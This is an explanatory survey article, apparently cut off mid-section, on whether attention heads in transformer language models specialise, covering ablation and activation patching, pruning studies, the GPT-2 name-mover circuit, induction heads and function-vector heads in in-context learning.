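# Functional specialisation of attention heads: adapting language models from few examples and interpreting in-context learning

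## What is an attention head, and what would it mean for one to specialise?

An attention head is one of several small units that work in parallel in each layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 144 heads. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted four models with between 512 and 1,200 heads each to new tasks by training a single number per head that scales the head's output. This can work only if heads do different work, so that turning some up and others down changes what the model is good at. Researchers call this division of labour functional specialisation. The term covers several distinct claims, and telling them apart requires some knowledge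 of what a head computes and how researchers test it.

### What a head computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention layer, which consists of heads, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running total at each token position as the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means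 that token is more likely to come next.

Stack the residual-stream vectors of $s$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $z$. A single head then computes

$$h(z) = A\,z\,W_V W_O, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(zW_Q)(zW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The four $W$ matrices are the head's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn each token's vector into two shorter vectors of $d_k$ numbers, a query and a key. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key scores how well the two match, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. (A mask, which the formula leaves out, blocks later tokens, so that each token draws only on itself and what came before.) The entry $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$. $W_V$ compresses the vector at $j$ to $d_k$ numbers, 64 in GPT-2 small,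 and $W_O$ expands the result back to $d$. For token $i$ the head therefore adds

$$h(z)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, z_j W_V W_O .$$

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". If a head at the final "to" puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens, it adds to the stream at "to" 0.6 times the "Mary" vector multiplied by $W_V W_O$, plus small contributions from the other tokens. The pattern $A$ determines which tokens the information comes from, and the product $W_V W_O$ determines how the head transforms it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, so two heads could have the same attention pattern and write entirely different things.

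The usual presentation of attention obscures the fact that heads are separate at all. It lays the intermediate results $r_m = A_m z W_V^{(m)}$ of the $n$ heads side by side and multiplies the lot by one large output matrix. But cut that matrix into horizontal blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\begin{bmatrix} r_1 & r_2 & \cdots & r_n \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{(1)} \\ W_O^{(2)} \\ \vdots \\ W_O^{(n)} \end{bmatrix}
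= \sum_{m=1}^{n} r_m W_O^{(m)} = \sum_{m=1}^{n} h_m(z).$$

The attention layer changes the stream from $z$ to $z + \sum_m h_m(z)$. All its heads take the same $z$ as input, and no head's term depends on another's. An experimenter can therefore delete, halve or double one term without changing the others in that layer. This independence is exact, but it holds only within the layer. Later heads and MLPs receive the altered stream and may compute something different, which is the main difficulty in the experiments below.

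### Learning from a prompt

MLPs work on one token position at a time, so only heads can carry information from one part of a text to another. That makes them the natural place to look for the mechanism of in-context learning, the ability to do a new task from examples in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the ability famous with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. A short few-shot prompt might run:

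> Label each film-review excerpt Negative or Positive.
>
> that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature → Positive
>
> two hours of noise in search of a plot → Negative
>
> a small film with a very large heart →

The first excerpt comes from SST-2, a standard collection of review sentences that Oikarinen and colleagues use, and the other two are invented. A capable model continues with "Positive". Its parameters do not change. Whatever it took from the examples exists only in its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes while processing this text, and is lost when the prompt is removed. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens. They left open whether a model learns such a task from scratch or recognises one from its training. Later researchers have linked this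 ability to learn from examples to particular heads, chiefly induction heads, which look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and function-vector heads, whose outputs encode a compact description of the task.

Fine-tuning, the older method, trains the model further on labelled examples. This changes the model's parameters, so the effect lasts and the prompt does not need to contain the examples. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, and warned that a model may learn accidental patterns in a narrow training set.

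Whether fine-tuning or in-context learning generalises better seems to depend on the test. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning generalised better on artificial formal languages when the test strings came from the same language as the examples, and the in-context results varied far more between models. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information through fine-tuning and in context, tested several kinds of generalisation, and found that in-context learning can be more flexible. These results are compatible because handling more examples of the same kind is different from handling something new.

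### Switching a head off, or swapping its output

A head's contribution is a separate term in a sum, so a researcher can replace it and see how the model's behaviour changes. The common replacements test different things.

| Intervention | What replaces the head's output | What a change in the model's answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The model relies on something in the output, possibly only a constant part of it |
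| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a set of reference prompts | The model relies on the part that varies across those prompts |
| Activation patching, corrupted into clean | The head's output on an altered prompt | The original output was necessary for the right answer |
| Activation patching, clean into corrupted | The head's output on the original prompt | That output is sufficient to bring the right answer back |

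Zero ablation is the simplest method, but Wang and colleagues found it noisy in practice. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset. Mean ablation preserves that offset, but its results depend on which prompts are averaged. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same templates with three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept that information. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) attributes to Chan and colleagues a further objection to both methods, which is that they take the model too far from any state that real inputs produce.

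Activation patching reduces this problem by using an output from a real run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with factual recall. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's output with the saved version, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and state the location of a landmark, so a shift can only reflect which landmark is named. To find the components that track the language of the prompt, the experimenter would instead patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

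Patching in the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one in a clean run has no effect because the other still produces it, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss heads that matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a clean output may not fit the corrupted context around it, and recommends combining patching with ablation, fresh prompts and control patches of unrelated states. Heimersheim and Nanda also caution that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used to obtain it.

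### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a head specialised may mean any of the following:

- The head attends to a recognisable kind of token, such as names or the previous word. The evidence is its attention pattern $A$.
- The head writes a recognisable kind of information, for example by raising the logit of whichever name it attends to. The evidence is its output, or the product $W_V W_O$.
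- Removing the head harms one task and spares others. The evidence is an ablation with at least two tasks to compare.

These are three separate facts about a head, as the heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small show. Three of them, which the researchers named Name Mover Heads, attend from the final "to" mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. They also copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed the vectors of various names through these heads' $W_V W_O$, the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so attention patterns alone would not distinguish them from the Name Mover Heads.

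Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads, which attend to names and copy them, at once and expected the behaviour to fail. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. Ablation shrank this gap by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the names took over.

These heads do contribute in the intact model, however. The gap fell sharply when the researchers altered only a head's direct route to the output, which gave the other heads no chance to react. Ablation measures whether a model can do without a head, not whether the model uses it. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), when one of the two heads that lower the scores of names is ablated, the other often compensates. Such compensation is usually incomplete (Heimersheim and Nanda cite roughly 70% of the lost effect), so ablating a single head will more often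 understate its role than hide it completely.

A head can also have a striking attention pattern but output almost nothing. The weights in each row of $A$ must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. If $W_V$ maps that token's vector to nearly zero, the head writes almost nothing. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for inactive heads in 14 models. They found that, on average, they could zero more than 12% of heads on a given input and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within one percentage point of the original. The size of a head's output identified these heads better than its attention weights did.

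Attention to the first token is still some evidence of how much a head matters. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the deeper-layer heads that attend to it most also tend to matter least when ablated. But this tendency does not reliably predict the importance of an individual head. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports heads with similar amounts of this attention whose removal had opposite effects on performance. The clearest example comes from a transformer for tables of data rather than language. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two heads in the same layer with equally concentrated attention, one of which has a large effect when ablated and the other almost none. Findings like these are why the field moved from inspecting attention maps to intervening on heads, a shift that Kadem and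 Zheng trace in detail in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

A head's output on one kind of text can also mislead, because the head may do other things elsewhere. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method that works out a head's function from its parameters, without running the model on any text. Its results matched those of Wang and colleagues for all five heads, but also showed that each head implements many relations besides copying or suppressing names. The label "Name Mover" is accurate for one family of sentences but describes little of what the head does elsewhere. Ablation on a single task has the same limitation, because removing a head that is essential to that task may ruin many others too. An experiment therefore has to compare the effect of removing a head across tasks or kinds of text. In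 a test by Guo and colleagues, recounted by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, the effect of zeroing a head in Llama-2-7B depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, and a head that was dormant on Wikipedia could be zeroed without hurting performance there.

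## What evidence shows that heads specialise?

The first evidence that heads specialise came from studies of attention patterns in 2019. Researchers have since tested the idea by intervening on heads more and more selectively. The early studies still shape the debate, though they examined translation systems and BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, rather than today's chat models.

### The first studies, 2019

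In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads in the base version of BERT. For each word, they took the other word that a head attended to most as that head's prediction. They compared these predictions with the grammatical annotations of sentences from the Wall Street Journal. One head linked articles such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, where always choosing the next word would score 51.7%. Another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. A third linked expressions that refer to the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a system of hand-written rules.

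Clark and colleagues found a handful of narrow specialists, but no head that did well at grammar as a whole. The best head scored 34.5% across all relations, not much above the 26.3% for always choosing the next word. For some relations, such as nouns that modify other nouns, even the best head barely beat its baseline. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns, to which this relation does not apply, attend mostly to a separator token, and small changes in the attention to that token hardly affect BERT's output. They removed no heads, so their results do not show whether BERT relies on the specialists.

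In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed heads from translation models, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They concentrated on the encoder's 48 heads and found three roles among those that contributed most to the output. Positional heads attend to an adjacent word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads track a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object, clearly better than guessing from a fixed distance would. The third role is attending to the rarest words in the sentence, which one head in the first layer does in every model.

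To find out how many heads the model needs, they multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_m$, so that the attention layer adds $\sum_m g_m h_m(z)$ to the stream. This is the same place in the formula where Oikarinen and colleagues later put their head weights. Voita and colleagues then continued to train the encoder together with its gates on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_m P(g_m \neq 0).$$

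The gates are random during training, and the second term penalises each gate that is likely to stay open. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Almost every gate ended up either fully open or fully closed.

Removing 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered its English-to-Russian score by 0.15 BLEU. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, and the full model scored about 30. On film subtitles, an easier task, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads with recognisable roles were pruned last, and a subtitle model cut to 17 heads still had every role that the researchers had identified. With fewer heads, the roles began to change, and positional heads started to track syntax as well.

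Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In an English-to-French model, they zeroed the 96 encoder heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. Most layers needed only one head, but keeping only the best head in the last layer through which the decoder attends to the source sentence lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, the largest drop. When they removed heads across the whole network, starting with those that mattered least, they could remove about 20% of heads from the translation model and about 40% from a BERT model before performance dropped sharply.

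The results of the two pruning studies seem to conflict. Voita and colleagues put gates on every head in the model, including those in the decoder, and could close about 60% of them for a loss of 0.24 BLEU, three times the share that Michel and colleagues could remove. The studies used different models, but the difference in procedure probably matters more. Voita and colleagues trained the model during pruning, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed heads had done, whereas Michel and colleagues removed heads from a finished model without retraining it.

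### A circuit of 26 heads

Pruning ranks heads by importance but does not show how they work together. The most detailed account of how they do is still the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads to seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
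|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat |
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Second "John" | Use that record to detect the repeat by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Final "to" | Carry the repeat signal to the end and steer later heads away from "John" |
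| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Final "to" | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Final "to" | Copy the name when the Name Mover Heads are missing |

The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, here "John". These heads affect the answer indirectly, by changing the queries of the Name Mover Heads and so where those heads attend. Attention patterns alone could not have revealed this dependence. Wang and colleagues showed it by replacing the output of the S-Inhibition Heads with output from altered sentences, which made the Name Mover Heads attend less to "Mary" and more to "John".

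To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. The remaining heads preserved about 87% of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. This is strong evidence of a division of labour, but only for one sentence pattern in one small model. The circuit also contains considerable duplication, with two routes for detecting the repeated name and eight backup heads.

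### Drawing on the prompt or on memory

Researchers have recently studied broader functions of attention heads in larger models. A model can take an answer from its prompt or from what it learned in training, and the two may conflict. For example, suppose a model is given a text in which Mike Tyson was a firefighter and is asked about his work. It can answer "firefighter", from the text, or "boxer", from training.

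Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used such conflicts to sort the heads of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their method starts from the logit of the model's answer, passes it backwards through the network and divides it among the components that contributed to it. Let $R_h$ be the share that goes to head $h$, counting only positive contributions. Each head's score is then

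$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{with text}}\left[R_h(\text{false answer in the text})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{without text}}\left[R_h(\text{true answer})\right].$$

The researchers called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest scores parametric heads. (In-context here means only that a head uses the prompt. The prompt need not contain solved examples.)

Kahardipraja and colleagues checked the labels by ablation. In Llama 3.1, ablating 20 heads of the relevant kind cut the share of correct answers by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and on whether the model had a text to consult. Ablating randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The ranking of heads came from one set of questions and still held on another. Ablating parametric heads did little harm when the answer was in the text, and slightly helped when the text was false. Ablating in-context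 heads, however, also made the model worse at answering from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that some of these heads process the question, which the model needs in either case.

They tested that idea by splitting the in-context heads into task heads, which respond to the question, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer out of the text. They saved the outputs of 40 task heads while the model processed a question about one person, then added those outputs while it processed another person's biography with no question attached. Llama 3.1 answered the missing question correctly 95% of the time, compared with 18% when they used random heads. These task heads did not help with translation, but the researchers found a separate set of 15 that did. However, heads in the middle of the ranking had mixed roles, and the cut-off at 100 was chosen for convenience.

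Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found a large effect from far fewer heads. They studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A typical prompt was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", and they measured how often the model repeated the false claim. For each model, they picked the five heads that pushed its output most strongly towards the answer in the prompt and replaced those heads' outputs with averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the upper half of the network.

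| Model | Follows the prompt, intact | Change without five context heads | Average change without five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.675 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.263 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, base | 0.645 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.220 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma, base | 0.870 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, tuned | 0.369 | −0.34 | 0.00 |

In all six cases the chosen heads had a larger effect than any of the ten random sets. The drops are smaller in the tuned models partly because those models seldom repeat the false claim even before ablation. Five memory heads, which push towards the stored fact, had a much weaker effect. Ablating them raised prompt-following by 0.04 to 0.25, and in Llama this increase was within the range of the random sets. The prompts were narrow, with one-token answers and mostly questions about athletes.

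Instruction tuning changed the models' behaviour a great deal, yet eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights existing heads rather than recruiting new ones. If ordinary training works this way, adapting a model through head weights alone seems more plausible.

### Turning a concept up or down

Some heads seem to specialise in particular subjects. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) searched for these heads using lists of related words, such as country names. For each word in its vocabulary, a model has a vector that converts the residual stream into that word's logit. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a head's output they could reproduce by combining the vectors for the words on a list. A head scores high for countries if its output consists largely of country-name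 vectors.

In Mistral-7B, flipping the sign of the eight highest-scoring heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly. Flipping random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. A simpler method selects heads by the average logit they give to country names, and flipping those heads reduced performance on both kinds of question equally. This contrast separates heads that matter for countries from heads that matter for trivia in general.

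The same technique can suppress or strengthen a concept in a model's output. In LLaVA, a model that describes images, flipping 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by five instead raised the frequency of the target words by more than 60% for colours, sentiments and quantities. In Mistral, flipping 32 heads cut toxic responses by 34% on one test set and 51% on another.

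Flipping the sign of a head's output $h$ is a stronger intervention than zero ablation, though. It changes the residual stream by $-2h$ rather than $-h$, so the model receives the opposite of the head's contribution instead of just losing it. The experiments show that these heads can control a concept, but they are weaker evidence that the intact model relies on the heads for it.

### Designing a model around the differences

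*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts specialisation to practical use. The computation required for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention requires less because it compresses everything so far into a fixed-size summary, but it loses exact details. If only a few heads need those details, the others could switch to linear attention.

Tan and colleagues looked for the heads critical for retrieval in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 heads. They hid a number or code in a long text, asked the model for it, and replaced each head's output with its output from a version of the text with a different answer. They held later attention outputs fixed so that other heads could not compensate. They found that 29 heads were critical for retrieval and 407 had a negligible effect. Ten layers contained both a critical head and several replaceable ones, so selecting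 whole layers could not have separated the two kinds. Disabling the top few heads destroyed retrieval, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect.

They then built hybrid models that kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads, chosen in five ways, and trained them identically.

| How the quarter was chosen | Retrieval, up to 32,000 tokens | Retrieval, 64,000 to 256,000 tokens | Hard reasoning tasks |
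|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| At random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
| At random across the network | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| Most important within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| Most important across the network | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |

The last row is strong evidence that the identity of the heads matters, but the fourth row qualifies this. When every layer had to keep the same number of heads, choosing the important ones worked no better than choosing at random on the longest texts. Most of the gain on those texts came from being able to concentrate ordinary attention in the layers that need it. Heads that are replaceable for retrieval still contribute to other tasks, since scores on hard reasoning declined as Tan and colleagues converted more heads to linear attention.

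### Redundancy or specialisation?

If 88 of 96 heads can be removed one at a time without a measurable effect, heads may be largely interchangeable, and the labels researchers give them may describe little more than their attention patterns. A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. Most layers in the translation model of Michel and colleagues could work with a single head. Voita and colleagues found several heads tracking the same grammatical relation, and saw roles move to other heads as heads were pruned. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are also consistent with this reading.

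However, heads are not truly interchangeable, because it matters a great deal which ones an experimenter removes. In the experiments on prompt-following, country names and retrieval, removing the selected heads did serious damage, while removing random sets of the same size did little. Michel and colleagues also found that the heads whose removal hurt performance most on one kind of text tended to be those whose removal hurt it most on another, with a correlation above 0.5.

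Even so, the same few heads may matter most on every task. Random controls cannot rule this out, and neither can the correlation, which might even suggest it. Selective damage is evidence against it, as when disabling certain heads harms performance on country questions more than on other trivia, or disabling parametric heads harms recall from memory but not reading from a text. These comparisons are the best evidence for specialisation, but there are fewer of them than there are papers that use the term.

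The two readings are also compatible, because a model may have several heads for one job, or more heads than it has jobs. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a toy mathematical model of attention in which the relevant signal can take a limited number of forms. With two modified versions of the softmax, the trained heads divide these forms among themselves, and a model with $H$ heads and $F$ forms can lose about $H - F$ heads without much harm, leaving roughly one specialist per form. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) starts from a different theory, in which separate heads keep stored relations from interfering with each other. It similarly predicts both specialisation and a range within which heads can be pruned safely.

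Spare heads may also be useful during training, even if the finished model can do without them. Voita and colleagues pruned an English-to-Russian model from 144 heads to 36, then trained a new model from scratch with the same arrangement of heads. The new model scored 28.56 BLEU, half a point below the pruned one. Starting with more heads seems to make it more likely that some of them learn an important role.

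### How training increases specialisation

Differences between heads grow as a model learns. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at each stage of training a small German-to-English model. After one or two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as it would if all heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of heads and keep 85 to 90% of the score.

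Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, measured specialisation itself, with a test borrowed from neuroscience. If damage to one brain region impairs speech but not vision, and damage to another impairs vision but not speech, the two functions depend on different regions. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. Li and colleagues trained a model on two tasks, $A$ and $B$, and found the 30% of heads that matter most for each, $H_A$ and $H_B$. Writing $RP_A(H)$ for the share of its performance on $A$ that the model keeps without the heads $H$, they defined

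$$D_A = RP_A(H_B) - RP_A(H_A), \qquad D_B = RP_B(H_A) - RP_B(H_B).$$

A task's score is positive if removing its own heads lowers performance more than removing the other task's heads. In BERT, for example, accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 94.1% to 85.9% without the heads for that task, but only to 92.4% without the heads for matching questions to answers. The gap between those two reduced accuracies is 6.5 points, which is 6.9% of the original 94.1%, so the news task's score is 6.9%. The question task scored 13.3%, and the average of the two scores is 10.1%.

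Li and colleagues ran this test on seven models and ten pairs of tasks, and found a double dissociation every time they trained the whole model. When they froze BERT's encoder and trained only the output layers, most scores were small. Training the encoder as well raised the average score by 6.3 percentage points. So most of the separation between these tasks developed as the pretrained model learned them. The separation was weaker for similar tasks, which shared many important heads. Even dissimilar tasks overlapped. For example, removing the heads for topic sorting cut accuracy on the question task from 91.1% to 65.0%.

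The researchers then tried to increase the separation. In the last part of training, each task could update only the attention heads most important to it. Specialisation rose, and average scores on a standard set of nine language tasks improved by 0.76 points across five models. The benefit was larger when a model trained this way had to learn something new from very little data. With four labelled film reviews, BERT's accuracy at judging sentiment rose from 72.2% to 80.5%. But updating a random 30% of heads for each task raised it to 77.8%, so about two thirds of the gain came from giving each task its own subset of heads, and the rest from choosing the most important ones.

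## Which heads does in-context learning depend on?

Researchers have attributed in-context learning mainly to induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads. On current evidence, FV heads matter more when a model performs a new task from solved examples. Induction heads matter more for another ability also called in-context learning, which is predicting ordinary text more accurately as the context gets longer.

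### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again. An induction head predicts that B will come next. In a novel that has already mentioned Mrs Dursley, for example, it raises the logit of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". The prediction takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at B attends to the token just before it and writes into B's residual stream a record that A came before.
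2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A. Its key matrix $W_K$ picks up the record at B, so the query matches B's key and most of the attention goes to B.
3. The head's $W_V W_O$ copies what the head attends to, which raises the logit of B.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A share no information until the previous-token head supplies it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a different route in GPT-2, where the earlier head looks up the position of the first A and the induction head attends to the next position. The rule works by either route for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. But it can also mislead the model. For example, after two mentions of Mrs Dursley, a model with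 induction heads is worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

To find induction heads, researchers give the model $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again. Random tokens form no familiar phrases, so only the repetition can help. At position $s+i$ the model meets the $i$th token for the second time, and an induction head should attend to position $i+1$. The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, is the average attention weight that a head puts there:

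$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}.$$

For the sequence "lamp seven grey lamp seven", $s$ is 3. If a head's attention weight is 0.9 from the second "lamp" to the first "seven" and 0.7 from the second "seven" to "grey", its score is the average, 0.8. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeated 50 tokens and averaged the scores over 1,000 such sequences. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011.

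The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their larger models, a few heads had the right attention pattern but lowered that logit.

### Better predictions late in a text

Olsson and colleagues knew that "in-context learning" had two meanings. It could mean doing a task from a few examples, or it could mean that a model's loss falls as it gets further into a text. They chose the second because it does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks, and they expected the two to go together on average. If $L_t$ is the average loss at token $t$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, their measure was in essence

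$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

Yin and Steinhardt later named this the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy.

The study covered 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In those with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose sharply early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. The rise typically came after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models cannot form induction heads, and the difference did not rise sharply in them.

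Two interventions gave evidence for the link beyond the coincidence in timing. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token's key could mix in the key of the token before it. This replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer can perform induction. With this change, even one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. In the second, they ablated heads one by one in models of up to six layers. In the small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference.

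They had no ablations for their large models, so for those they relied on the matching timing and on examples of induction heads that did more than copy. When the model translated a sentence, one such head attended to the next source word to be translated. Another worked on invented lines such as "March snake: 0", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

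They therefore argued that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models too. They rated the evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for large ones. Another explanation they gave is that the jump may mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

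One finding by Olsson and colleagues should have raised doubts about the measure. After the jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, although large models are far better at learning tasks from examples. They found this strange and partly explained it by suggesting that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which a comparison between tokens 50 and 500 cannot detect.

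### Heads that carry a task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) started instead with more than 40 simple few-shot tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, and looked for heads whose output encodes the task itself.

For each task $t$, they ran the model on many correct few-shot prompts and averaged each head's output at the final token. Averaging blurs the particular words in each prompt and keeps what the prompts share. The result, $\bar a^{\,t}$, is the head's typical output when the examples demonstrate $t$. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, such as:

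> hot → small
>
> big → dark
>
> light → cold
>
> tall →

These examples no longer show that the task is to give opposites, so the model gives the right answer, "short", less probability. Todd and colleagues replaced one head's output with $\bar a^{\,t}$ and measured how much of that probability came back. For a head $a$, a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and a right answer $y$, the effect is

$$E(a \mid \tilde p) = P\left(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde p\right).$$

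Suppose "short" has a probability of 0.10 on the prompt above and 0.16 after the replacement, an effect of 0.06. If two other shuffled prompts give effects of 0.02 and 0.01, the average effect is 0.03. A head's FV score is its average effect over all tasks and prompts, and the heads with the highest scores are the FV heads. The score comes from activation patching from clean prompts into corrupted ones, so a high score does not show that the intact model depends on the head.

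In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected ten of the 448 heads. At the final token, these heads attend mainly to the labels of the examples. That resembles the attention of an induction head, but not all ten behave like induction heads on other texts with repeated tokens. Adding up their average outputs gives the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t},$$

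where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. The researchers added this one vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, and tested it on prompts with shuffled labels and on prompts with no examples at all. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

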